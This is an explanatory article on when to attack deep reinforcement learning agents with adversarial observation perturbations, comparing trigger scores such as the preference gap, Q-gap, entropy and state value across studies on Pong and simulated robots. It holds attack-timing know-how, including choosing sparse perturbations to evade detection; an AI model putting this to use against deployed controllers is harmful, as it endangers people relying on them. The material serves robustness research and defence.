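# When to attack a deep reinforcement learning policy: timing rules based on action preference and value gaps

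## Why would an attacker perturb only some of an agent's steps?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers first found in image classifiers that a small, deliberately computed change to a network's input, often too small for a person to notice, can change its output. The networks that choose agents' actions share this weakness, so an attacker can mislead a trained agent by altering what it observes, either at every step of a task or only at a few. Choosing the steps is a separate research problem. In the simplest methods, the attacker takes one number from the agent's network at each step and attacks when that number reaches a threshold.

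Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a trained agent is. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that attacks agents on 20 simulated robotics and control tasks. The benchmark is meant to test, before deployment, whether a controller fails when its camera images stay corrupted and whether it recovers once the corruption stops. Researchers also use attacks in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods that expose an agent to attacks while it learns, so that it copes better with disturbances later.

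### An agent that plays Pong

In the video game Pong, an agent and its opponent each move a paddle up or down to hit a ball. The agent loses a point when it misses the ball and gains one when its opponent does. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, then the environment (here, the game) advances and returns a reward, which in Pong is usually zero. A full run of L steps is an episode.

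The agent's network receives an observation, which differs from the state, the actual situation in the game. In the Atari experiments described below, the observation consists of the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels and reduced to brightness values between 0 and 1. It includes several images because a single one would not show which way the ball is moving. Papers on attacks often write s for both the state and the observation, which causes little confusion unless someone tampers with the images.

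A policy maps each observation to an action, or to a probability for each available action, written π(a|s). The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in an episode. Many training methods discount the return by multiplying each reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows its policy.

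Suppose the ball is about to reach the agent's side of the screen near the top, and the agent can only move up or down. Moving up will probably save the point, so Q(s, up) might be 0.7. Moving down loses it, so Q(s, down) might be −0.9. If the policy chooses up with probability 0.95 and down with probability 0.05, then V(s) = 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × (−0.9) = 0.62. When the ball is still at the far side, the two action values are close because the agent has time to correct a wrong move.

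The game does not provide these values, so the agent has to estimate them. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) trains an actor, which outputs the action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates V. More generally, a critic is any network that learns alongside the policy and estimates V or Q. An attacker with access to the agent's network can use all these outputs as the agent's own estimates of how much depends on the current step, though they may be wrong.

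### From an altered image to a lost point

An observation perturbation is a small change to the agent's input that leaves the environment unchanged. In Pong, for example, the attacker intercepts the game's image and slightly raises or lowers the brightness of its pixels. The policy network computes an action from the altered image, and the paddle moves the wrong way in the real game. The perturbation doesn't change the ball's true position, the rules, the scoring or the weights of the agent's network. The agent under attack is usually called the victim.

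Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained agents in this way on four Atari games, Pong among them. They computed the changes with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a cheap technique from image classification. It works out for each pixel whether more or less brightness would make the victim's preferred action less likely, and then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction. In symbols, the perturbation is

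η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where x is the observation, y the victim's own output, and J a loss that grows as the network moves weight away from the action it originally ranked highest. The method takes for granted that this action is a good one, in other words that the victim plays well.

The effect was large for all three training methods that Huang and colleagues tested. In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the victim's score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level and is lost when the image is stored in that format. The change is therefore invisible on a screen, and an attacker needs access to the numbers that enter the network. In another variant, they allowed large changes to a few pixels, and the best perturbation in one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one.

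Huang and colleagues perturbed every observation of the episode. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, named this the uniform attack. "Uniform" here means that the attacks are spread evenly over time. It is unrelated to a uniform action distribution, in which a policy gives every action the same probability.

The uniform attack still works against agents without special defences. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGSM at every step lowered the average score of a DQN agent in the Atari game Breakout from about 356 to 34. An agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a later and widely used method, fell from about 427 to 41. FGSM had very little effect on agents that had been trained with perturbed observations. The 2017 results, like most of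 the early work on timing, therefore describe undefended agents.

### Reasons to attack less often

Lin and colleagues called the uniform attack preliminary and gave two reasons. One is that perturbing every observation could make the attack easier to detect. An attacker keeps each perturbation small to escape notice, but each altered input gives a monitor another chance to spot something odd. The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues did not test it, since they measured the victim's score and did not run a detector.

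The advantage of perturbing fewer steps also depends on keeping each perturbation the same size. If the attacker enlarges the perturbations to make up for their smaller number, the advantage can disappear. In energy forecasting, for example, *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) compares an attack on every time step of the input with an attack on 40% of them, adjusted to do nearly as much damage. The detector, which draws shorter samples from the series and checks whether they agree, missed 1.0% of the sparse attacks and 1.9% of the full ones. The paper attributes this small difference to the larger change at each altered step. A forecasting model is not an agent, so the figures do not carry over to Pong, though the mechanism might.

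The other reason is that many steps hardly affect the reward. Lin and colleagues show this by applying the same kind of attack at two moments in a game of Pong. At step 25 the ball is far from the victim's paddle, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. At step 84 the ball is close, and a perturbation switches the victim's action from up to down, so the paddle misses the ball and the victim loses a point. An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier produces any wrong label, whereas an attack on an agent is measured by how much reward the victim loses. In many tasks rewards are rare, so a wrong action often doesn't reduce the reward.

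The harm from perturbing one step depends on which other steps the attacker perturbs. Perturbing step 25 alone does no harm because one wrong move shifts the paddle only a little, and the victim has plenty of time to move it back. If the attacker also perturbed the next thirty steps, the paddle might end up too far away to get back in time, and the wrong move at step 25 would have contributed to the miss.

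Choosing which steps to attack is also harder when the agent has a memory. The DQN and A3C agents in these Atari experiments use only the last four images, so an altered image directly affects their decisions only briefly. The agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked carry a summary of the past from step to step. An altered image can corrupt that summary and influence decisions long after the images are clean again. Zhang and colleagues report that early perturbations were especially harmful to such agents, so an early step may be worth attacking even if it looks unimportant on the screen.

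A real attacker may also lack the computing power, bandwidth or access to alter every frame, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Lin and colleagues wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. For each step t there is a variable b_t, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 otherwise, and a perturbation δ_t, the change to the image. The attacker chooses all of them so as to

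minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L)

subject to

- s̄_t = s_t + b_t δ_t for every step t,
- b_t ∈ {0, 1} for every step t,
- b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ.

R₁ is the victim's expected undiscounted return from the first step onwards. Under the first constraint, the victim receives the true observation s_t where b_t = 0 and the perturbed one where b_t = 1. The last constraint caps the number of attacks at Γ, which is much smaller than L. The formula doesn't limit the size of a single δ_t, but in their experiments Lin and colleagues stopped the search for a perturbation once the change to the image was smaller than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just under two brightness levels of an 8-bit image.

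Finding an exact solution is infeasible for any episode of realistic length. The attacker either perturbs a step or leaves it alone, so three steps allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 schedules and L steps allow 2^L. For a 100-step episode, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even with the cap, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to pick exactly 25 of the 100 steps. Every schedule also needs its own perturbations, each a list of 28,224 numbers, one for every pixel of the four images. Problems that mix yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities are called mixed-integer programs and are hard to solve in general.

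A further difficulty, specific to agents, is that the attacker cannot inspect the observations s₁, …, s_L in advance, because they depend on the victim's actions. If a perturbation at step 10 changes the victim's action, the paddle is in a different place at step 11, so the image is different, and all later observations may differ too. To find out what a schedule achieves, the attacker would have to play through the episode with that schedule, repeatedly if the game involves chance.

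Lin and colleagues therefore gave up on the exact solution and split the problem into how to attack, which concerns δ_t, and when to attack, which concerns b_t. At each step they attack, they search for a perturbation that moves the victim from its most preferred action to its least preferred one. For this they use an optimisation method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is slower than FGSM but had already defeated several defences. They choose b_t one step at a time, using a simple rule.

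Choosing b_t and δ_t separately makes the problem tractable, but the rule for b_t doesn't depend on whether the perturbation will succeed in switching the action, nor does the search for δ_t depend on what the attacker plans for later steps. Lin and colleagues therefore present the method as a heuristic, and it doesn't guarantee a schedule close to the best one.

### Triggers

A rule of this kind is a trigger. It consists of a score, which is a number computed from the current observation, and a threshold β:

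b_t = 1 if score(s_t) ≥ β, and b_t = 0 otherwise.

At each step, the attacker intercepts the true observation, runs it through the victim's network and computes the score. If the score is at least β, the attacker computes a perturbation and passes on the altered image; otherwise, the victim receives the original observation. The search for a perturbation takes the most computation, and this method runs it only at steps where the score reaches β.

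To time an attack this way, the attacker needs the victim's network or a substitute for it. Attackers without access to the network commonly train a substitute agent on the same task and compute the timing from that agent, as He and colleagues did in part of their experiments. How well the timing works then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the victim.

A trigger takes no account of future steps or of how many attacks have already been made. It fires at step 30 even if a far better opportunity will come at step 40. The method therefore does not enforce the cap Γ. Lin and colleagues say only that the threshold β is related to Γ. A higher threshold means fewer attacks, but the number in a given episode becomes known only as the episode unfolds. Other schedules use no score, such as attacking every nth frame in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and some methods plan ahead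 or learn when to attack.

The attacker also has to choose the threshold β. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises triggers for relying on a threshold set by hand, and notes that attackers disagree on whether to attack above or below it. Those who want the most damage per attack act when the victim strongly prefers one action, while those who care more about stealth act when the action values are close together. Lin and colleagues take the first approach, and their score is the preference gap, the probability of the victim's most preferred action minus that of its least preferred one.

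## How does an attacker measure how strongly an agent prefers one action?

A policy that outputs action probabilities makes its preferences easy to read. If it gives one action a probability of 0.95, the agent takes that action 19 times out of 20 when it receives that observation. The preference gap of Lin and colleagues reduces the whole list of probabilities to one number:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

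It equals 0 when every action has the same probability and 1 when the policy is certain of one action.

### From the probabilities to the attack

For example, suppose a Pong agent has three actions, up, stay and down, and the attacker sets the threshold β to 0.6 (the numbers are invented). When the ball is close to the paddle, the network might assign 0.90 to up, 0.08 to stay and 0.02 to down. Then c = 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, which is above β, so the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the network choose down, its least preferred action. When the ball is on the far side, the values might be 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Then c = 0.05, which is below β, so the attacker leaves the image alone.

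The probability of the least preferred action enters the score, and the action itself becomes the target of the perturbation. Lin and colleagues choose this target because they want the action that reduces the victim's reward the most, and they use the victim's own ranking as a guide to which action that is. An attacker who only wanted the victim to do something else could stop at the first image that changes its preferred action. The ranking is a weak guide when several actions have similarly low probabilities. If the network gives 0.97 to one action and about 0.01 to each of three others, the target depends on differences in the third decimal place.

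Lin and colleagues justify the score by arguing that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly only when every action is equally good, so forcing a different action does not reduce its reward. If the agent strongly prefers one action, they argue, that action is critical and the agent will lose reward by taking another. In their Pong game, the agent strongly prefers up to down at step 84 and has no preference at step 25.

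The argument applies only to a well-trained agent, because an untrained network also gives the actions nearly equal probabilities, and these carry no information about the game. Even for a well-trained agent, the score measures only how strongly the policy prefers one action, and the attacker has to infer from this how much reward is at stake.

The preference gap also depends on the number of actions. With two actions of probability p and 1 − p, it equals |2p − 1|. With many actions, the smallest probability is close to zero, so c is close to the largest probability. For example, the full Atari joystick allows 18 actions. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.4, the other 17 add up to 0.6, so the smallest is at most 0.6 / 17, or about 0.035. The rule then amounts to attacking whenever the most likely action has a probability of about β or more.

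Interchangeable actions lower the preference gap, c. In Atari games, moving up with the fire button pressed often has the same effect as moving up without it. A policy that moves up 96% of the time may give each version a probability of 0.48, which keeps c below 0.5. If k actions tie for first place, none can have a probability above 1/k, so c can't exceed 1/k. An attacker who sets β at 0.6 will therefore miss every step at which two actions are equally good and all the others are disastrous.

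### Agents that output values instead of probabilities

A DQN outputs action values and no probabilities, so Lin and colleagues convert the values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b. They then compute c(s) from p as before. The constant T is the temperature, which sets how sharply differences in value become differences in probability. Lin and colleagues set T to 1 in their experiments.

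The conversion comes from Huang and colleagues, who used it only to compute perturbations with FGSM. A DQN chooses the action with the highest value, and almost any tiny change to the image leaves that choice, and therefore the loss, the same. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM can't use it to compute a perturbation. A softmax over the action values, with temperature 1, changes smoothly with the pixels and gives FGSM a usable gradient. The DQN agents themselves still chose the action with the highest value.

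A DQN agent takes the action with the highest value, however small the lead, so c(s) does not measure how often it takes each action. If up has a value of 0.51 and down 0.50, the agent always moves up, but the softmax score is close to zero. For an A3C agent, the score comes from action probabilities learned directly in training. Both scores use the same formula and range from 0 to 1, but the same value of β may not indicate the same strength of preference in both.

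In the Pong position where up is worth 0.7 and down −0.9, a policy that moves up with probability 0.95 has a preference gap of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A DQN with the same two action values has a gap of 0.66, because the softmax at T = 1 converts them to probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. A threshold of 0.8 would trigger an attack on the first agent but not the second, although the position and the action values are identical.

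With only two actions, the softmax version has a simple form:

c(s) = tanh(Δ / 2T),

where Δ is the difference between the two action values and tanh is a function that rises steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. At T = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.05, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 5 gives 0.99. Beyond that, the score hardly moves, so a step with a difference of 5 and one with a difference of 50 look the same to the trigger.

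The score depends only on the differences between action values. If both values in the example rise by 100, the probabilities stay at 0.83 and 0.17. The score is therefore the same whether the victim is far ahead or far behind, as long as the gap between the action values is the same.

An attacker who can read the action values may also skip the softmax and use the Q-gap directly:

Q-gap(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a).

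In the Pong example, the Q-gap is 0.7 − (−0.9) = 1.6. It doesn't shrink when two actions are equally good. Suppose the agent has two actions that move the paddle up, worth 0.7 each, and two that move it down, worth −0.9 each. The Q-gap is still 1.6, while the softmax score halves from 0.66 to 0.33.

The Q-gap has no fixed upper limit because it is measured in units of reward. If a programmer multiplies all rewards in a game by ten, a correctly trained network's Q-gap becomes ten times as large. The attacker therefore has to look at typical Q-gaps for each game, and sometimes for each agent, before choosing a threshold.

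A variant of the Q-gap compares the best action's value with the average across all actions instead of with the worst action's value. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists both as measures of a state's importance. If three of four actions are worth 0.7 and one is worth −0.9, the Q-gap is 1.6, but the best action exceeds the average by only 0.4. The variant measures how much the victim would lose on average by picking an action at random, while the Q-gap measures the loss when the attacker can force the worst action. The Q-gap is therefore a closer match for a perturbation meant to make the victim choose its lowest-valued action.

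### The two best actions, and the spread over all of them

The preference gap and the Q-gap both compare the highest-ranked action with the lowest, but another score compares the top two. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, define the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. They wanted training methods that widen this gap, so that small errors in the estimated values are less likely to put the wrong action first. An attacker can compute the gap between the top two actions from either their values or their probabilities.

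Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, use the whole distribution. Their score is the normalised Shannon entropy,

ζ(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log m,

where m is the number of actions and an action with zero probability contributes nothing to the sum. Dividing by log m puts the result on a scale from 0, for one certain action, to 1, for a uniform distribution. Since a low value means a strong preference, the comparison runs the other way: the attacker perturbs the observation when ζ(s) is below a threshold ζ*, and leaves it alone otherwise.

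Qu and colleagues reason much as Lin and colleagues do. Low entropy indicates that the policy is confident in its action, and they assume that attacking such a frame will disrupt the policy effectively. They plot the score over a game of Pong, and it is low when the ball is near the paddle and close to 1 when the ball is far away.

The following table gives the three scores for three distributions over four actions. The range is the preference gap c(s).

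| Action probabilities | Range | Top-two gap | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By all three scores, the first distribution is the best moment to attack and the uniform one shows no preference. The scores differ on (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The range and the entropy place it halfway between the other two, but its top-two gap is zero, the same as for the uniform distribution, so a trigger based on that gap wouldn't fire there at any threshold above zero.

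Such a distribution could arise when a car has to steer around an obstacle. Left and right are equally good, while driving straight on or reversing is bad. An attacker who can force the car straight on should attack, and the large range correctly indicates this. The small top-two gap is a better guide if the attacker can only disturb the first choice without controlling what replaces it, because the car may then just turn right instead of left.

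The right score therefore depends on the kind of perturbation that follows it. Lin and colleagues use the range with a perturbation aimed at the least preferred action, so the score and the perturbation match. Qu and colleagues use entropy with a perturbation that succeeds when any other action overtakes the original favourite. In a state like (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), a tiny change to the image is enough to succeed, but the victim loses nothing by switching to the other good action. Their trigger would fire in this state if the threshold were above 0.5.

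The range and the entropy can also rank states in opposite orders. A state with action probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) has a range of 0.60 and an entropy of 0.69, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has 0.50 for both. The first state is the better one to attack by range, because its range is higher, but the second is better by entropy, because its entropy is closer to certainty. The measures can disagree because the range ignores the two middle actions, whereas the entropy rises when they take a larger share.

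The choice of score matters only when the agent has three or more actions. With two, the range and the top-two gap are the same number, and the entropy falls whenever that number rises, so any threshold on one score selects the same steps as some threshold on another.

### What the attacker has to see

An attacker can compute the preference gap, the top-two gap or the entropy using only the policy's action probabilities for the current observation, which take one query per step to obtain. Qu and colleagues' whole attack relies on this kind of access, treating the policy as a black box that takes an image and returns action probabilities. When the trigger fires, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most promising candidates, searches for a few pixels to change. It stops as soon as the most probable action changes, or after 400 evaluations.

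Lin and colleagues also need the network's structure and weights, because they compute the perturbation by working backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Their timing rule doesn't need this access, so an attacker could keep it and replace the perturbation method with one that only needs queries.

For a DQN, the attacker needs the action values. Qu and colleagues added a softmax layer to their DQN agents so that these would return probabilities like the others. This hides less than it seems to. For any two actions a and b,

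Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = T · log(p(a|s) / p(b|s)),

with the natural logarithm. An attacker who knows T can therefore recover all the differences between the values, including the Q-gap. In the Pong example, log(0.83 / 0.17) is about 1.6, the original difference. The calculation fails for an A3C policy because its probabilities don't come from action values in this way.

An A3C agent doesn't supply a Q-gap directly, because its critic estimates only V(s). *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) describes how to estimate Q(s,a) by trying each action for one step in a simulator from the current state, then adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state. This requires a simulator that can return to the same state for each action, which an attacker who only intercepts camera images doesn't have. The paper is about choosing moments that show a person when a policy can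 be trusted. It defines these critical states either as states where the policy's entropy falls below a threshold or through action values.

The paper reports that the version with action values was more reliable in practice, because a policy may exploit features of its environment to keep its entropy high. Its example is action clipping, in which the environment cuts off any command beyond a limit. If a motor's limit is 1, a policy can spread its commands widely between 1 and 5 and get the same result each time. The policy's entropy is then high, so an entropy trigger would skip that state even if any other action would greatly reduce the agent's reward.

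*Critical States* points out that entropy has the advantage of covering continuous actions, such as a steering angle. The preference gap needs a finite list of actions with a probability for each. A steering angle has infinitely many values, and the least likely one is usually an extreme angle with a probability density near zero, so subtracting that density changes almost nothing.

*Counterfactual Trajectories* uses entropy because its method produces no action values. The text calls for negative entropy, which is highest when the policy is certain, but the printed formula is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy is indifferent between actions. Using the formula as printed would select the states where the choice of action seems to matter least.

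If an interface returns only the chosen action, the attacker can't read these scores directly. When the policy samples its actions from its probabilities, the attacker can submit the same observation many times and count how often each action is returned. A DQN that always takes the highest-valued action returns the same one every time, however large or small the gap between its top two values, so the attacker has to compute the score from a substitute agent.

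### Where the idea comes from

Lin and colleagues describe their preference function as similar to an idea by Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*. Farahmand wanted to explain why agents often play almost perfectly although their estimated action values are still far from correct. He considered problems with two actions and defined the action gap in a state x as

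g(x) = |Q*(x,1) − Q*(x,2)|,

where Q* is the action value under the best possible policy.

Suppose the two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. The agent still chooses the better action as long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap, here 0.2. If the gap is only 0.01, a small error can make the agent choose the wrong action, but it loses only 0.01 in value. Errors therefore do little harm unless they are large enough to reverse a wide gap.

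Farahmand turned this into a bound on the loss over a whole problem. It assumes that small gaps are rare, in the sense that the probability of meeting a gap between 0 and t is at most c_g · t^ζ for some constants c_g > 0 and ζ ≥ 0. (This ζ has nothing to do with the entropy score of Qu and colleagues.) The expected loss from acting on the estimates is then at most proportional to

‖Q̂ − Q*‖^(1+ζ),

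where Q̂ is the estimate and the double bars stand for its largest error in any state. When ζ = 1, halving the largest error cuts the bound to a quarter. In an example with 500 states in a row and a discount factor of 0.95, the error of the estimates shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^k after k rounds of computation, and the loss in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). Over 20 rounds, that reduces the error to about 36% of its earlier size and the loss to about 15%.

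If we treat an observation perturbation as a deliberate error in the estimates, Farahmand's reasoning implies that a large gap marks a step where the wrong action loses a lot of reward, and where the network's outputs must change a lot before that action ranks first. The preference rule therefore selects the steps where the perturbation must change the outputs most. How large a change to the image this requires depends on how sensitive the network is to its input, which none of the scores measures.

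The attacker computes the preference gap from the output of the victim's network, whereas Farahmand's gap uses the true values of the best policy, which nobody knows in a game such as Pong. Farahmand also defines the gap for only two actions and leaves the extension to more for later work. With two actions, best minus second best equals best minus worst, so the top-two gap of Bellemare and colleagues and the range of Lin and colleagues are both natural extensions of his definition.

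Earlier research on teaching came closer to a complete trigger. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) let a trained agent advise another that was still learning the same task. The teacher watches the student and can tell it which action to take up to n times. Because a single move can decide the outcome in some game states while any move will do in others, Torrey and Taylor proposed saving advice for the states where the choice matters. They measured a state's importance, I(s), by the Q-gap in the teacher's action values, and had the teacher give advice whenever I(s) ≥ t and advice remained. They called this importance advising. Their baseline set the threshold t to zero, so the teacher used up its advice in the first n states.

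An attacker can turn importance advising into a timed attack based on the Q-gap by replacing the advice with a perturbation and the teacher's values with the victim's. Lin and colleagues don't cite the work on importance advising, so its resemblance to their attack may be a coincidence. Importance advising has a counter, which their trigger lacks. An attacker limited to a fixed number of perturbations could add one with a single line of code, but would risk reaching the limit before the most important step.

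Torrey and Taylor tested the idea on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a slope, and on Pac-Man. In both games, importance rose and fell repeatedly during an episode. Its scale differed between the games, with plotted values up to 200 in Mountain Car and 500 in Pac-Man, and between teachers in Mountain Car. An attacker who uses the raw Q-gap faces the same problem of units.

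Torrey and Taylor credit the measure to earlier work by Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was in a given state. They argue that it indicates importance better when it is computed from a teacher's fully learned values than from a student's half-learned ones. The same subtraction can thus measure how sure an agent is or how much depends on its choice, and an attacker using the preference rule treats the agent's confidence as a sign that its choice matters.

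The distinction also matters with deep networks. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) applied importance advising to a team of three DQN agents that had to occupy three landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid. All three were still learning while they advised each other, so none could count as an expert. Before giving advice, an agent therefore also checked how familiar it was with the situation, measured by how well one network had learned to predict the output of a second, fixed network. The triggers of Lin and colleagues and Qu and colleagues include no such check. If an attack pushes the victim into situations it rarely met in training, its network still produces a gap, but there is less reason to trust it.

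Action values also depend on how the agent acts afterward. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a teacher's values are correct only if the student goes on to follow the teacher's policy. A student that takes one piece of advice and then returns to its own policy may gain much less than those values predict. Similarly, an attacker who uses the Q-gap assumes that the victim acts normally after the perturbed step. If it does, and the value estimates are right, the Q-gap gives the loss in expected return from a single forced mistake, but not from several in a row.

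Bellemare and colleagues give a small example in which this difference can be calculated. An agent can eat cake, which brings a reward now but may lead to a bad state with a large lasting loss, or it can abstain, which has a value of 0. Eating once and then always abstaining has a value of −ε, so the action gap is ε. Eating at every opportunity has a value of −ε / (1 − γ/2). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.10 by eating once and about 0.18 by eating every time. An attacker who forces the agent to eat every time causes the larger loss, but the action gap remains 0.10.

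## How do triggers based on the expected return work?

A trigger based on the expected return uses the state value V(s), which the critic of an agent such as A3C estimates, whereas the preference gap and the Q-gap compare the victim's actions with each other. Schott and colleagues list this kind of trigger alongside the preference gap and say that the timing requires one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output).

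### Attacking when the expected return is high

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) perturb a frame only when V, computed from the original frame, is above a threshold. They reason that an attack should disrupt the agent at crucial moments, when it is close to a reward.

An idealised game of Pong shows why V rises before a reward. Suppose the agent wins a point every 100 steps, never loses one, and discounts rewards with γ = 0.99. Then, j steps before the next point,

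V = 0.99^j / (1 − 0.99^100).

V is about 0.58 just after a point, 0.95 halfway to the next one and 1.58 when the agent wins it. With a threshold of 1.4, the attacker would perturb the last 12 steps before each point.

Kos and Song used a threshold of 1.4 in their own experiment, on an A3C agent that had learned to play Pong from images of 42 × 42 pixels. They computed the perturbations with FGSM at a size of 0.001 and compared four schedules:

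| Schedule | Frames perturbed | New perturbations computed | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | All | For every frame | Strong |
| Every tenth frame | About 125 per episode | For every tenth frame | Weak |
| Every frame, reusing the last perturbation | All | For every tenth frame | As strong as the first schedule |
| Only when V is above 1.4 | About 120 per episode | For each perturbed frame | Strong |

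The value rule did far more damage than injection every tenth frame, although both used almost the same number of perturbations. Kos and Song plot the scores but do not state the size of the difference. At one perturbation every ten frames, 125 perturbations take about 1,250 frames. If episodes under the value rule were about that long, it also perturbed roughly one frame in ten.

A perturbation computed for one frame still worked on the next nine, so an attacker who is short of computing power could reuse perturbations and save most of the computation without timing the attack. Altering only a few frames still requires a rule such as the threshold on V.

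The comparison with every tenth frame doesn't show why the value rule did better. V usually changes little from one frame to the next, so the frames with V above 1.4 probably came in runs, like the 12 consecutive steps in the idealised game. Injecting every tenth frame instead gives the agent nine unperturbed frames to correct each mistake. Some of the value rule's advantage may therefore come from perturbing several frames in a row, whatever the value of V. Perturbing runs of the same length at random times would separate this effect from the effect of choosing frames by V, but Kos and Song did not include such a control.

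An agent can also be close to a reward when its next action matters little. Just before the agent wins a point in Pong, the ball is travelling towards the opponent. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* classifies such states as non-critical because the agent's paddle movements hardly matter. The rule could still work if V rises earlier, while the agent is lining up a shot that the opponent cannot reach. Kos and Song plot V over one episode but do not relate its peaks to the ball's position.

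Kos and Song tested the value rule in only one game, with one training method and one threshold, on a victim that had no defence. They also found that agents trained further on noisy or perturbed images learned to withstand some FGSM perturbations, but they did not test the rule on those agents.

V has one advantage over the preference gap because interchangeable actions do not lower V. For example, Kos and Song checked the six actions in their version of Pong by hand and found only three different effects: up, down and no movement.

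### Attacking when the expected return is low

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, use the opposite rule. They attack only when

V(o) < C_vul,

where o is the observation and C_vul is the threshold. They give two reasons why a low value may indicate vulnerability. The situation itself may be precarious, as when a running robot is about to fall, or the policy may perform poorly from that observation onwards. The second reason is weaker, because a victim that will do badly anyway has less reward to lose.

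Xiong and colleagues' paper is mainly about a defence in which one network detects altered observations and another is meant to restore the originals. To test it, they attacked simulated robots in five tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), where a robot earns reward mainly by moving forward. For each task they used one policy trained with PPO and one trained with TD3, a method for continuous actions whose policy always chooses the same action for the same observation.

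The experiments combined the timing rule with four ways of computing a perturbation. One pushes the action as far as possible from the original, another lowers its estimated action value, a third uses a trained attacker, and the last steers the robot towards harmful actions chosen by a planner. Without the defence, these attacks were usually severe. The TD3 policy for Humanoid scored between 420 and 585 under attack, compared with about 5,500 when undisturbed. For Hopper, the range was 267 to 1,629, compared with about 3,600. The attack on action values did much less damage to the PPO policy for Walker2d, which still scored 3,510, compared with about 4,000 when undisturbed.

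Xiong and colleagues tuned C_vul by searching for a value that reduced the reward about as much as an earlier trained attacker had, with as few perturbations as possible. They suggest a simple linear search or Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next value. Either way, the attacker has to run trial attacks on the victim or a copy of it before the real attack.

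The paper does not give the thresholds or the resulting attack rates, and it does not compare the low-value rule with a high-value rule or with random timing. The low rewards therefore show that the combination of timing and perturbation works, but not how much the timing contributes.

### Why the direction depends on the task

Kos and Song, like Xiong and colleagues, want to reduce the victim's reward as much as possible with few perturbations. The high-value and low-value rules differ because they are based on different assumptions about where a mistake loses a lot of reward. This differs from the disagreement in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where some attackers choose states with similar action values to stay stealthy.

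In the idealised Pong game, the agent has to act correctly to collect a reward. If a wrong action just before the point forfeits it and the next chance comes 100 steps later, V falls from 1.58 to 0.58. Fifty steps earlier, the agent can correct a wrong action and lose almost no return. Mistakes therefore reduce the return most when V is high.

A running robot earns reward continuously and has to avoid a fall, which in the usual versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid ends the episode. Suppose it earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99. If it can run forever, V = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If it will certainly fall after ten more steps, V is about 10. If it is stumbling and has an even chance of recovering, V is halfway between them, at 55. The following table adds invented figures for the effect of one wrong action:

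| Situation | V | Expected return after one wrong action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running steadily | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Stumbling | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| Certain to fall | 10 | 10 | 0 |

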